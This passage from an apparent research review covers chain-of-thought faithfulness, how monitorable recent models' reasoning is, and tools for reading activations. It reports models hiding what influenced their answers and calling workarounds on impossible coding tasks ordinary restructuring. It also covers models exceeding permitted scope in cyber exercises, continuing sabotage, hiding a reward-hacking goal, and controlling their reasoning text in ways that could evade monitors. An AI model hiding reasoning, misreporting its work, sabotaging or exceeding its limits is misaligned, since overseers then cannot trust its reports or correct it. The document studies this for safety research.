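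Which judge is better depends on the purpose. A bare mention of the professor is enough for a monitor that flags responses for closer review. Someone who wants to know why the model chose C needs an acknowledgment that the professor's opinion affected the choice. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless it is reported with the question the judge answered.

### Tasks that are too hard to do without writing

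The hint test is also limited because copying a hinted letter takes almost no computation, so a model can do it without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied to the hint studies in 2025 that written reasoning stays informative when a task is too hard to do without it. This argument relies on the limit on serial computation in a single pass, which forces a model to write out long calculations even if it leaves out influences that take less computation.

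Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting their chains of thought short, paraphrasing them or inserting mistakes. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied whether difficulty explains this variation. They collected questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. In a maths problem they might change a 2 to a 7. In other tasks they inserted a false statement, such as a confident assertion of the wrong answer. They recorded how often the error led to a wrong answer. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B-IT,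 a small model from Google.

| Tasks | Normal accuracy | Planted error carried through |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

This comparison mixes task difficulty with type of error, because only the maths problems had altered numbers. Jia and Mu therefore also tested false statements in the school maths problems and altered numbers in a harder task, the multistep arithmetic of BIG-Bench Hard. The false statements carried through 6.5% of the time, still far less often than on harder tasks. The altered numbers carried through 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% in school maths. Difficulty mattered for both types of error. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B. It was weaker in a small model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, and that model carried fewer errors through in general.

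The results point in the direction METR's argument predicts, but they measure how strongly the text constrains what comes next, not how much the model depends on it. Within MMLU, errors carried through 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology and 53.7% in "global facts". Recalling a fact doesn't take a long calculation, so it's more likely that the model had learned the facts poorly and therefore followed a confident false statement.

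A model that recovers from a planted error may still be using its written reasoning. Jia and Mu call the text decorative when the model reaches the right answer without commenting on the planted step, which by their figures happened in 94.5% of the school maths cases. But the model kept writing after that step, so it could have taken the correct number from the question and redone the calculation in the later text. To show that the text made no difference, the researchers would have to stop the model from writing any more reasoning after the planted step.

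They also conclude that monitoring has a structural problem, because on easy tasks the text carries no signal and on hard tasks the error spreads before a monitor can intervene. The claim about hard tasks is too pessimistic. If a bad step in the text reliably leads to a bad answer, a monitor that reads the chain of thought before the system acts can use that step as a warning. The lack of signal on easy tasks is a real problem if a dangerous task is easy for the model.

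The choice of judge also affected this study, in which Jia and Mu used another model to separate silent recovery from explicit self-correction. The share it labelled as silent recovery ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four prompts. The count of errors that carried through can't vary this way, because it depends mainly on whether the final answer is wrong. Two people who labelled 500 cases without seeing the judge's labels agreed with each other on that distinction every time.

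### Training models to report what influenced them

If training causes unfaithful reasoning, different training should be able to reduce it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried this by rewarding chains of thought that help a reader predict what the model would do in a different situation.

Hase and Potts ran a model on a question with a cue, such as the opinion of a supposed professor, and again without the cue. A second model, the simulator, read the question, chain of thought and answer from the first run and predicted the answer from the second. If the model had followed the professor's opinion but presented the answer as its own conclusion, the simulator would tend to predict wrongly. The model then rewrote its chain of thought to state that the cue had influenced it, making up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction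 from the simulator. Hase and Potts trained the model to make the successful texts more likely and the misleading ones less likely, and repeated the process for up to six rounds.

The reward lets the model follow professors but discourages it from leaving out their influence or attributing its answer to a professor who made no difference. The simple hint test doesn't catch the second problem.

The training raised the monitor's G-mean by about 35 points on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It worked better than two simpler remedies, telling the model how the researchers would test it and having it reason for longer. Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before the training, but they gained more from it.

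Two results suggest that the models learned something narrower than how to report their own computation. When the second question was a general variation on the first, such as the same question about different things, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to cues against an answer. A model with good access to the causes of its answers, and a general habit of reporting them, should report a professor's influence in either direction. The gain may come partly from learning when a sentence about a cue tends to be correct, without using information about what the cue did inside the network.

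A monitor could still rely on such sentences as long as they keep predicting what the model does, but they would not explain how the model does it.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2

Monitorability has instead declined in the models that developers have released since. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, notes that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the measurements.

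OpenAI used three kinds of test. In intervention tests, the researchers changed something in the prompt, as in the hint test, and a monitor had to detect whether the change influenced the answer. In process tests, the monitor had to identify the steps the model had taken on problems with few possible solutions. In outcome tests, it had to predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task. The score was the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate, which is the square of the G-mean. To find out which material helped the monitor, OpenAI gave it only the chain of thought, only the model's actions and outputs, or everything.

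A monitor that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, as did a monitor that saw everything. A monitor that saw only the actions did better on Astra. OpenAI attributes most of the loss to shorter and sometimes empty chains of thought. When it compared chains of thought of similar length, much of the difference disappeared among the longer ones. So the loss came mainly from Astra writing less, rather than writing more misleadingly.

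However, part of the gap remained in some tests. In one set of health queries, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers while its chain of thought gave a rationale that appeared independent of the change, much as Turpin and colleagues had found in 2023. Astra's final answers in that set disclosed more about the influence than Sol's did. Young's 12 models showed the reverse pattern, as their answers omitted what their thinking text contained. There seems to be no fixed rule for whether a model's chain of thought or its final answer will disclose more.

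Wording also mattered. On coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described it as ordinary restructuring of the code. The monitor was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the gap could reflect how well one model interprets another's phrasing. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to the monitor's threshold combined with mildly euphemistic writing.

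OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. High controllability is a concern for monitoring, because a model that can change its reasoning text on request might also change it to hide something. Longer texts are harder to control, so OpenAI compared texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

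| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, the researchers asked models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about anything except the question. Astra filled its chain of thought with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, but still gave the correct answer. Its chain of thought didn't show how it found the name.

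A model can recall a name without reasoning in text, and when OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in text, it could still solve a much wider range of problems than earlier models could. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks Astra can complete this way may be about ten times as long as those earlier models could complete. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text. METR's argument therefore seems to hold for Astra, but it applies to fewer tasks than before.

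Astra's chain of thought is still informative about some kinds of misbehaviour. The UK institute tested the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises that prohibited attacks on internet targets. In a subset of runs likely to provoke such attacks, Astra often went beyond the permitted scope, but its chain of thought included reasoning about that scope every time, so a monitor could have seen that the issue had come up.

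Lindsey's update reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 can also do more than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning. The model's system card treats control over the chain of thought as one of several evasive abilities, according to Mowshowitz's review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already raised doubts about whether its written reasoning matched its actions. In one test, evaluators had models continue work in which someone had already taken small steps to sabotage a research project. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When it did, its outputs differed from its written reasoning much more often than was the case for earlier models.

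OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, says the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI still monitors the chain of thought alongside the model's actions, and is looking into methods that read activations instead.

### What causes unfaithful text

Unfaithful written reasoning is poor evidence that a network's internals are unreadable. If a network had one labelled neuron for every concept, its developers could still train it to follow a professor's opinion and write that it had worked out the answer alone. The text would mislead everyone who relied on it, but anyone could look up the "professor" neuron and see what had happened. Unfaithful text shows that the model did not write down something that mattered, and the reason may have nothing to do with how the network represents concepts.

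Training incentives plausibly explain why a model's written reasoning can leave out how it got its answer. A model rewarded for correct answers gains nothing by mentioning that it took one from a leaked key. If the reward also depends on the chain of thought, the model can learn to write reasoning that scores well. Developers can introduce this dependence by accident. AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic acknowledged that this might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets, but did not know by how much.

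The experiments fit this explanation fairly well. Nearly all of the 12 models Young tested are built on similar principles, yet their acknowledgement rates span 50 points. Training method predicts the rate better than size does. Hase and Potts improved their models' reports by training a small set of added weights, without changing the basic design or replacing its distributed code. If that code had prevented models from reporting a cue, this training should have failed.

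Incentives don't explain everything. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, yet the model's control over that text increased during reinforcement learning, along with its ability to work without writing. OpenAI is also quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause the increase. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* doubts the company's view that the loss of monitorability is mostly unrelated to recurrent depth, a technique that reuses layers to allow more computation before each token. If that doubt is justified, part of the loss is architectural. That would limit what prompting can reveal, but probing might still work, since computation that never passes through text can still leave traces in the activations.

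Researchers have found such traces where the text omitted or misrepresented the computation. Young reports that Boppana and colleagues used probes to show that models often settle on an answer early and then keep reasoning in writing as if they were still deciding. Jia and Mu trained probes to predict whether a model would recover from a planted error without mentioning it, correct it openly or carry it through. Their first probes were 99.9% accurate, but only because the labels partly reflected the kind of error. With better labels, accuracy fell to 75.0%. Anthropic also found evidence that, in some training cases, Mythos Preview had reasoned about how an evaluator would score its work without writing any of this down.

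None of these readings explains the computation. When Jia and Mu pushed activations along a single direction their probe had found, the model's behaviour didn't change. Pushing along eight directions at once changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where an error would have carried through.

A better argument for opacity would start with an influence known to be real, such as a hint that changes the answer, and show that researchers can find its effect in neither the written reasoning nor the activations. Hint tests already provide thousands of suitable cases, each paired with a run without the hint.

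## Whether internal activity can be put into words

A researcher who doesn't know what to look for needs some description of the activations to find an influence that the chain of thought leaves out. The researcher could ask the model about its own state or build a tool that translates the activations into words.

### Asking the model about itself

In 2023, Hu and Levy compared models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities the same models assigned to text, and found that the two can differ. For example, a model might give "the keys are lost" a higher probability than "the keys is lost" and still pick the second when asked which is grammatical. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

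A plausible answer is weak evidence too. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) cite earlier Anthropic work on a model that could add numbers but whose account of its method had little to do with how it reached the result. They note that people also invent explanations of their own mental processes.

To test a model's self-reports, researchers need to know in advance what there is to report, so they add a known concept to its activations. They can make a vector for a concept such as lightning by recording the model's activation when it is asked to talk about lightning and subtracting its average activation when it is asked to talk about other concepts. In October 2025, Lindsey added such vectors to models' activations, told the models that someone might have planted a thought, and asked whether they noticed one and what it was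 about. The models could sometimes name the concept, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later noted. The prompt did not contain the concept's name, so a model that named it was probably drawing on the altered activations. But because models succeed only some of the time, a model may report nothing even when there is something to report.

### Training a second model to translate

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. To use one, a researcher runs the original model on a text, saves some activations, and writes the oracle a prompt with one placeholder for each, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the program adds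 each saved activation v to the placeholder's own vector h, rescaled to the same length:

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

The oracle's remaining layers then process the result like any other input.

The training set had about a million examples, with answers that the researchers could take from the original text. The examples included questions about instructions the model had received, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and tasks in which the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the saved activations.

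Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a method that needs no questions or answers. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ, and the researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

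FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8 with descriptions of under 500 tokens.

This objective does not require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and first trained both parts on the resulting summaries. This kept the descriptions readable, but it may also have taught the verbaliser to write what Claude would expect a model to think.

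One of these systems helped explain a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They would probably not have learned this by questioning an oracle, since they had no reason to ask about the user's first language.

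### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens, which Dimofte and colleagues used in their maze study, produces only a ranked list of the single tokens that an activation tends to make a model say, but it takes just one extra matrix per layer and needs no second language model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July 2026. For each layer ℓ, they compute

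J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative is a matrix called a Jacobian. It records how much each number in the final vector changes when someone slightly changes each number in the earlier one. The average covers many pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, the researchers apply this matrix and then the model's usual last steps:

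lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here W is the model's own output matrix, and norm is the rescaling before it.

Dehaene and Naccache consider the averaging central to the method. It lets the lens find general dispositions to say a word, which are directions that make the word more likely across most prompts, and filters out effects specific to one context. For example, if pushing an activation in some direction raises the score for "seven" by 2 in one prompt and lowers it by 2 in another, the effects cancel and the lens does not associate that direction with "seven".

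In one example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completed with 49 without writing down any intermediate steps. At the last token, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 in somewhat later layers, and 49 only in the final layers.

In another experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", although the copied text contained no arithmetic. GPT-6 Astra's remarks about a ceramic mug also showed nothing about how it found its answer. The Sonnet example suggests that such hidden steps can sometimes be read from the activations.

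An idea with no single-token name, such as prompt injection, appears in the lists as separate words, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

Some of the noise comes from the tool. In the October *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version called the J++ lens. The original weights every position equally, including some with very noisy derivatives. The new version sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also changes how the derivatives are calculated and filters out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer,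 and in their tests it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

### Telling a reading from an invention

A translator that is itself a language model can write a convincing description of something that isn't in the activation. It may also answer correctly just by reconstructing the input text, since an activation often contains enough information to recover the text that produced it. Anyone who had read the text could give the same answer. Researchers call this text inversion, and to rule it out they need to test the translator on facts that the text does not contain.

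Karvonen and colleagues planted such facts by fine-tuning models on biographies of 100 fictional people. They then gave a fine-tuned model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle, a copy of the original model that had never seen the biographies, for that person's favourite food. Oracles for three open-weight models answered about 14% of such questions correctly, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The oracles therefore got some information from the activations.

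When asked directly, the fine-tuned open-weight models correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. The oracles' low scores are therefore hard to interpret. When a model has processed only a person's name, its activations may not yet contain information about that person's favourite food, and an oracle can't read information that is only in the weights.

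Models trained to conceal information are a harder test because asking them directly is less likely to work. In one set of tests, each model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. But oracles are often wrong, and they give an answer even when they have little evidence for it.

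Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, filtered the oracle's guesses by asking for the secret word ten times and accepting an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Without the filter, 46.6% of answers were correct. The filter kept 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those were correct. In 1,000 cases, that means about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong. The filter can't catch an error that the oracle makes every time.

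They also found that an oracle's probabilities can contain information that its answers don't express, as Hu and Levy found with the models they studied. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic, or telling the user what they wanted to hear, an oracle tended to answer "no" whether or not it was, so only 50% of its answers were correct. But its score for "yes" minus its score for "no" was higher for a sycophantic case than for an honest one 83% of the time.

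Better training data made oracles less vague. Bauer and colleagues split chains of thought in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part from activations in the first. They chose questions that were hard to answer from the first part's text alone. The improved oracles still often invented details. On a set of narrow tasks, extra training did not make them better than simple linear probes.

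The autoencoder has a built-in check against descriptions that leave out too much, because they produce poor reconstructions. But a false description can still help the reconstructor. For example, one system was given a passage about Korean historical records and named a source that the passage did not mention. Naming the wrong book from the right dynasty may still help rebuild the activation. Deleting true claims from descriptions harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be used for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat as training improved reconstruction.

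Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, and put more trust in claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. They tested these rules on claims about the input text, which can be checked directly, so the rules may not work as well for claims about what the model is thinking. They also checked whether the two parts had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

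Claims about the model's thinking need a causal test. Claude Opus 4.6 usually completes a couplet about a carrot with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers replaced the rabbit and related words in the description with a mouse and words to match, then converted both versions back into activations. They added the difference to the model's own activation, and the rhyme changed as intended in about half of the attempts.

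This edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another test, the researchers asked the model for an odd number but included a line of code in the prompt that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit named no number to copy. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the model's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of Opus 4.6.

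Whether a model privately suspects a test can't be checked directly, so the researchers checked whether the readings varied as expected. They ran the autoencoder on 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. The share of transcripts flagged exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. Rewriting the prompts to seem more realistic tended to lower the share. The readings are useful for comparing situations but do not measure how strongly a model suspects a test. In one blackmail scenario, the readings showed less awareness than the model openly expressed.

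The J-lens has no language model of its own that could produce a made-up story, but a reader can still make one up from its list of words. Models with planted goals also help to check such readings. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens output even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in the output for a comparison model without the planted goal.

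An autoencoder also revealed this kind of hidden goal, but its verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have drawn partly on information already in its weights. This is less of a problem for the lens or for an oracle made from the original model.

### Changing and removing the words

To find out what the model uses these words for, Gurnee and colleagues defined the J-space. The lens associates each token in the vocabulary with a direction in the residual stream. There are more of these directions than dimensions, so together they could describe almost any activation, and the definition therefore allows only a few at a time. An activation's J-space part is its closest approximation by a sum of a few directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

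The simplest test replaces the model's internal direction for one word with the direction for another. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

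The researchers chose J-lens directions for their effect on what a model says, so that effect is unsurprising. In a more informative test, they took a concept vector built without the lens, split it into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. The model's tasks were to name something it had silently chosen and to answer two-step questions like the one about the spider.

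| What the researchers swapped | Naming a choice: new item among the top five outputs | Two-step question: predicted answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | No effect | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the concept's variance in the first task and 10–15% in the second, but it accounted for most of the effect. The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by changing the J-space later in the network.

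Self-reports depend on the J-space too. The researchers planted single J-lens directions while the model read a question about injected thoughts, and it named the concept in 54% of trials. Disabling 1% of the attention heads in the relevant layers, the ones best placed to carry J-space content between tokens, cut this to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads did no harm. (The researchers had started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so they were testing whether it could name the concept and not whether it noticed the interference.)

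Finally, they removed the J-space's main contents by deleting the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Even the heaviest version had almost no effect on multiple-choice exam questions, judging sentiment or grammar, finding the odd one out, or extracting answers from a passage. But it reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. In translation, summarising, analogies, sonnet writing and trivia questions, the altered Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Performance on school maths fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

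Without its J-space, the model could still choose a trivia fact from a list, but it became much worse at producing one unaided. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore oversimplifies when it lists recalling simple facts among the things the model can do without its J-space. Gurnee and colleagues describe the difference as one between automatic and flexible processing, and acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks need the J-space.

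One of their experiments shows both kinds of processing using the same information. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

### Using the readings to detect unfaithful reasoning

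In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (October 2026) used the J-lens to detect when a model follows a hint without mentioning it. They first found words, such as "provided" and "assess", whose J-lens directions distinguished faithful from unfaithful chains of thought. They then divided each new chain into five stages and measured how closely the activations at each layer and stage matched those directions. A linear classifier used these measurements to label the chain faithful or unfaithful.

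One of their test sets, BonaFide, contains 1,016 chains of thought by models that followed a misleading hint. In 87.5% of them, the model failed to acknowledge the hint or credited an invented source. A classifier could score 87.5% by calling every chain unfaithful, so the researchers used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful chains. Such a classifier would then score 50%. Their method scored 85% with activations from Qwen3 and 88% with those from Llama 3.1. The better of two ordinary probes scored 82% and 79%, and language models that read the text scored 58% and 43%. Their method averaged about 75% over five test sets.

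These scores do not show that the method reads the computation behind an answer. Ten different models wrote the BonaFide chains, but the activations came from Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 as they read the finished text. Those activations reflect how a model responds to reading the text, which may differ from what happened in the model that wrote it. A chain's wording also shows whether it acknowledges a hint. The judges that did so badly were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have done much better. A test of the original computation would need activations from the model that followed the hint, recorded while it was choosing its answer.

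### How much lies outside the words

The J-space is strong evidence against the claim that every distributed code is opaque. As Dehaene and Naccache point out, it has no neurons of its own. Its directions run through the same units that carry everything else, yet researchers can read many of them as words and predict the effects of changing them. This readability emerged in training without anyone designing it, possibly because passing intermediate results along in a word-like form is convenient for a network that has to produce words.

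However, the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the activations at any layer. About 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once, and Dehaene and Naccache suspected that even this number was too high, because several related words can express a single idea. Later tests supported their suspicion. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer.

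Variance is a poor measure of importance, however. In the swap experiments, a small share of a concept's variance accounted for most of the effect. Activity outside the J-space may also be readable by other methods. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of fixed width, it has to track how many characters it has used, but no numbers appear in the lens, and swapping number words doesn't change where it breaks the line. If someone asks for the count, numbers appear and the same swap changes the answer. Researchers already knew from other methods that models represent line length, so the information was present before anyone asked, in a form the lens does not read.

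For safety, it matters whether anything dangerous stays in that other form. Sometimes it does not. In a test that tempted Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the model's suspicion was readable: words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before it had written anything. The suspicion was also part of the reason it behaved well. When the researchers removed these and similar words, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before.

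But Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit, if reinforced enough in training, might become as automatic as continuing a passage in Spanish and never enter the J-space. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a similar worry about their autoencoders. A model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, may be unable to put the trigger into words even when other techniques can detect it in the activations.

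## Whether distributed activity can be separated into readable features

A backdoor trigger that a model can't describe may still have its own direction in the activations. Researchers try to find such directions, without knowing what they represent, by splitting each activation into a few parts. Activations can be split this way even when every concept is spread across every unit, if the encoding meets certain conditions.

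### When a mixture can be separated

The linear representation hypothesis treats an activation h as a weighted sum of concept directions, a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ. Suppose that h has n numbers and that at most k of the m strengths differ from zero. No more than n directions can be exactly perpendicular. If there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and the Welch bound gives a minimum for the largest overlap:

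largest |dᵢ·dⱼ| ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1)))

For a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the largest dot product between any two concept directions must be at least 0.016, which is small. Choosing directions at random gives a lower bound on how many fit when the limit on dot products, the tolerance, is slightly looser. In n dimensions, the probability that two random directions have a dot product larger than ε in size is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). With 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about one pair in 400 million, so at least 28,000 directions can all stay within the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.2, about 6 × 10¹⁷ can.

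The number of concepts active at the same time is a tighter constraint. If k other concepts are active, each with a strength of at most 1, and μ is the largest overlap, the interference in a single reading is at most kμ. With 100 other active concepts and overlaps of 1/64, the interference is typically about 0.16 because the contributions partly cancel. If they all added together, it could reach 100/64, or about 1.6, which is more than the signal of 1.

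Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, show that the limit depends on who is reading. Suppose one fixed linear map has to read every combination of k concepts to a given accuracy. Garg and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions it needs grows almost as fast as k². A reader can do better by searching for the simplest explanation of each activation, for example by choosing the strengths that

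minimise |a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₘ|, subject to a₁d₁ + … + aₘdₘ = h

This search can succeed with a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k). For 100 active concepts out of a million, k² is 10,000 and k·log(m/k) is about 920. Both figures leave out constants, so they can be used to compare the two readers but not to estimate a real model's capacity.

The search is guaranteed to recover the exact strengths under four conditions:

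1. The activation really is a sum of concept directions, with nothing left over.
2. At most k concepts are active, and n is at least a certain multiple of k·log(m/k).
3. Different sparse combinations produce clearly different activations. A standard way to ensure this is to require, for some small δ, that (1 − δ)|a|² ≤ |a₁d₁ + … + aₘdₘ|² ≤ (1 + δ)|a|² whenever at most 2k of the strengths differ from zero.
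4. The reader knows the directions.

If there is a little noise, the recovered strengths are slightly wrong. Suitably many random dimensions satisfy the third condition with high probability, even though each random direction involves every unit. The three arrows at 120 degrees violate it, because they cancel when all are active. So whether a code is distributed does not settle whether anyone can read it. (Computing new concepts from stored ones takes far more room than storing them.)

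The first condition is an assumption about what training produces. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that a network trained to classify its inputs must represent the variables behind those inputs up to a linear map, provided that every variable matters for the task and training reaches the best possible solution. They also found that an image network's activation for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball was close to the sum of its activations for the two separately. But nobody knows whether training a large language model comes close enough to meeting these conditions, or whether text has a single set of underlying variables.

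The fourth condition fails outright because researchers aren't given the directions and have to learn them from the activations. Learning them can be impossible even when the first three conditions hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two concepts always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions.

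### Learning the directions

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network with one wide hidden layer. It computes

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line turns the activation into a long list of feature strengths, f. The second rebuilds the activation from them, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ |wᵢ|

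where wᵢ is the i-th column of W_dec. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. In a common variant called TopK, the network keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. A transcoder has the same form but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe what the layer computes.

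The autoencoder finds the strengths with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU instead of the ideal search, which would be slow to run for every token. The guarantee for the search therefore does not apply to the autoencoder, even if its directions are right.

The loss can also be lower for a wrong set of directions than for the right one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a dictionary with one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Suppose the model represents the two properties with perpendicular directions of length 1, and both have strength 1 when "lion" appears. The penalty for using both features is 2λ. A single "lion" feature pointing along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the activation equally well, with a penalty of √2·λ, or about 1.41λ. Training can therefore produce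 a feature that seems to mean "starts with L" but does not activate on "lion", which researchers call "feature absorption". The loss causes this, since the two directions in this example are perfectly separate in the model.

### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

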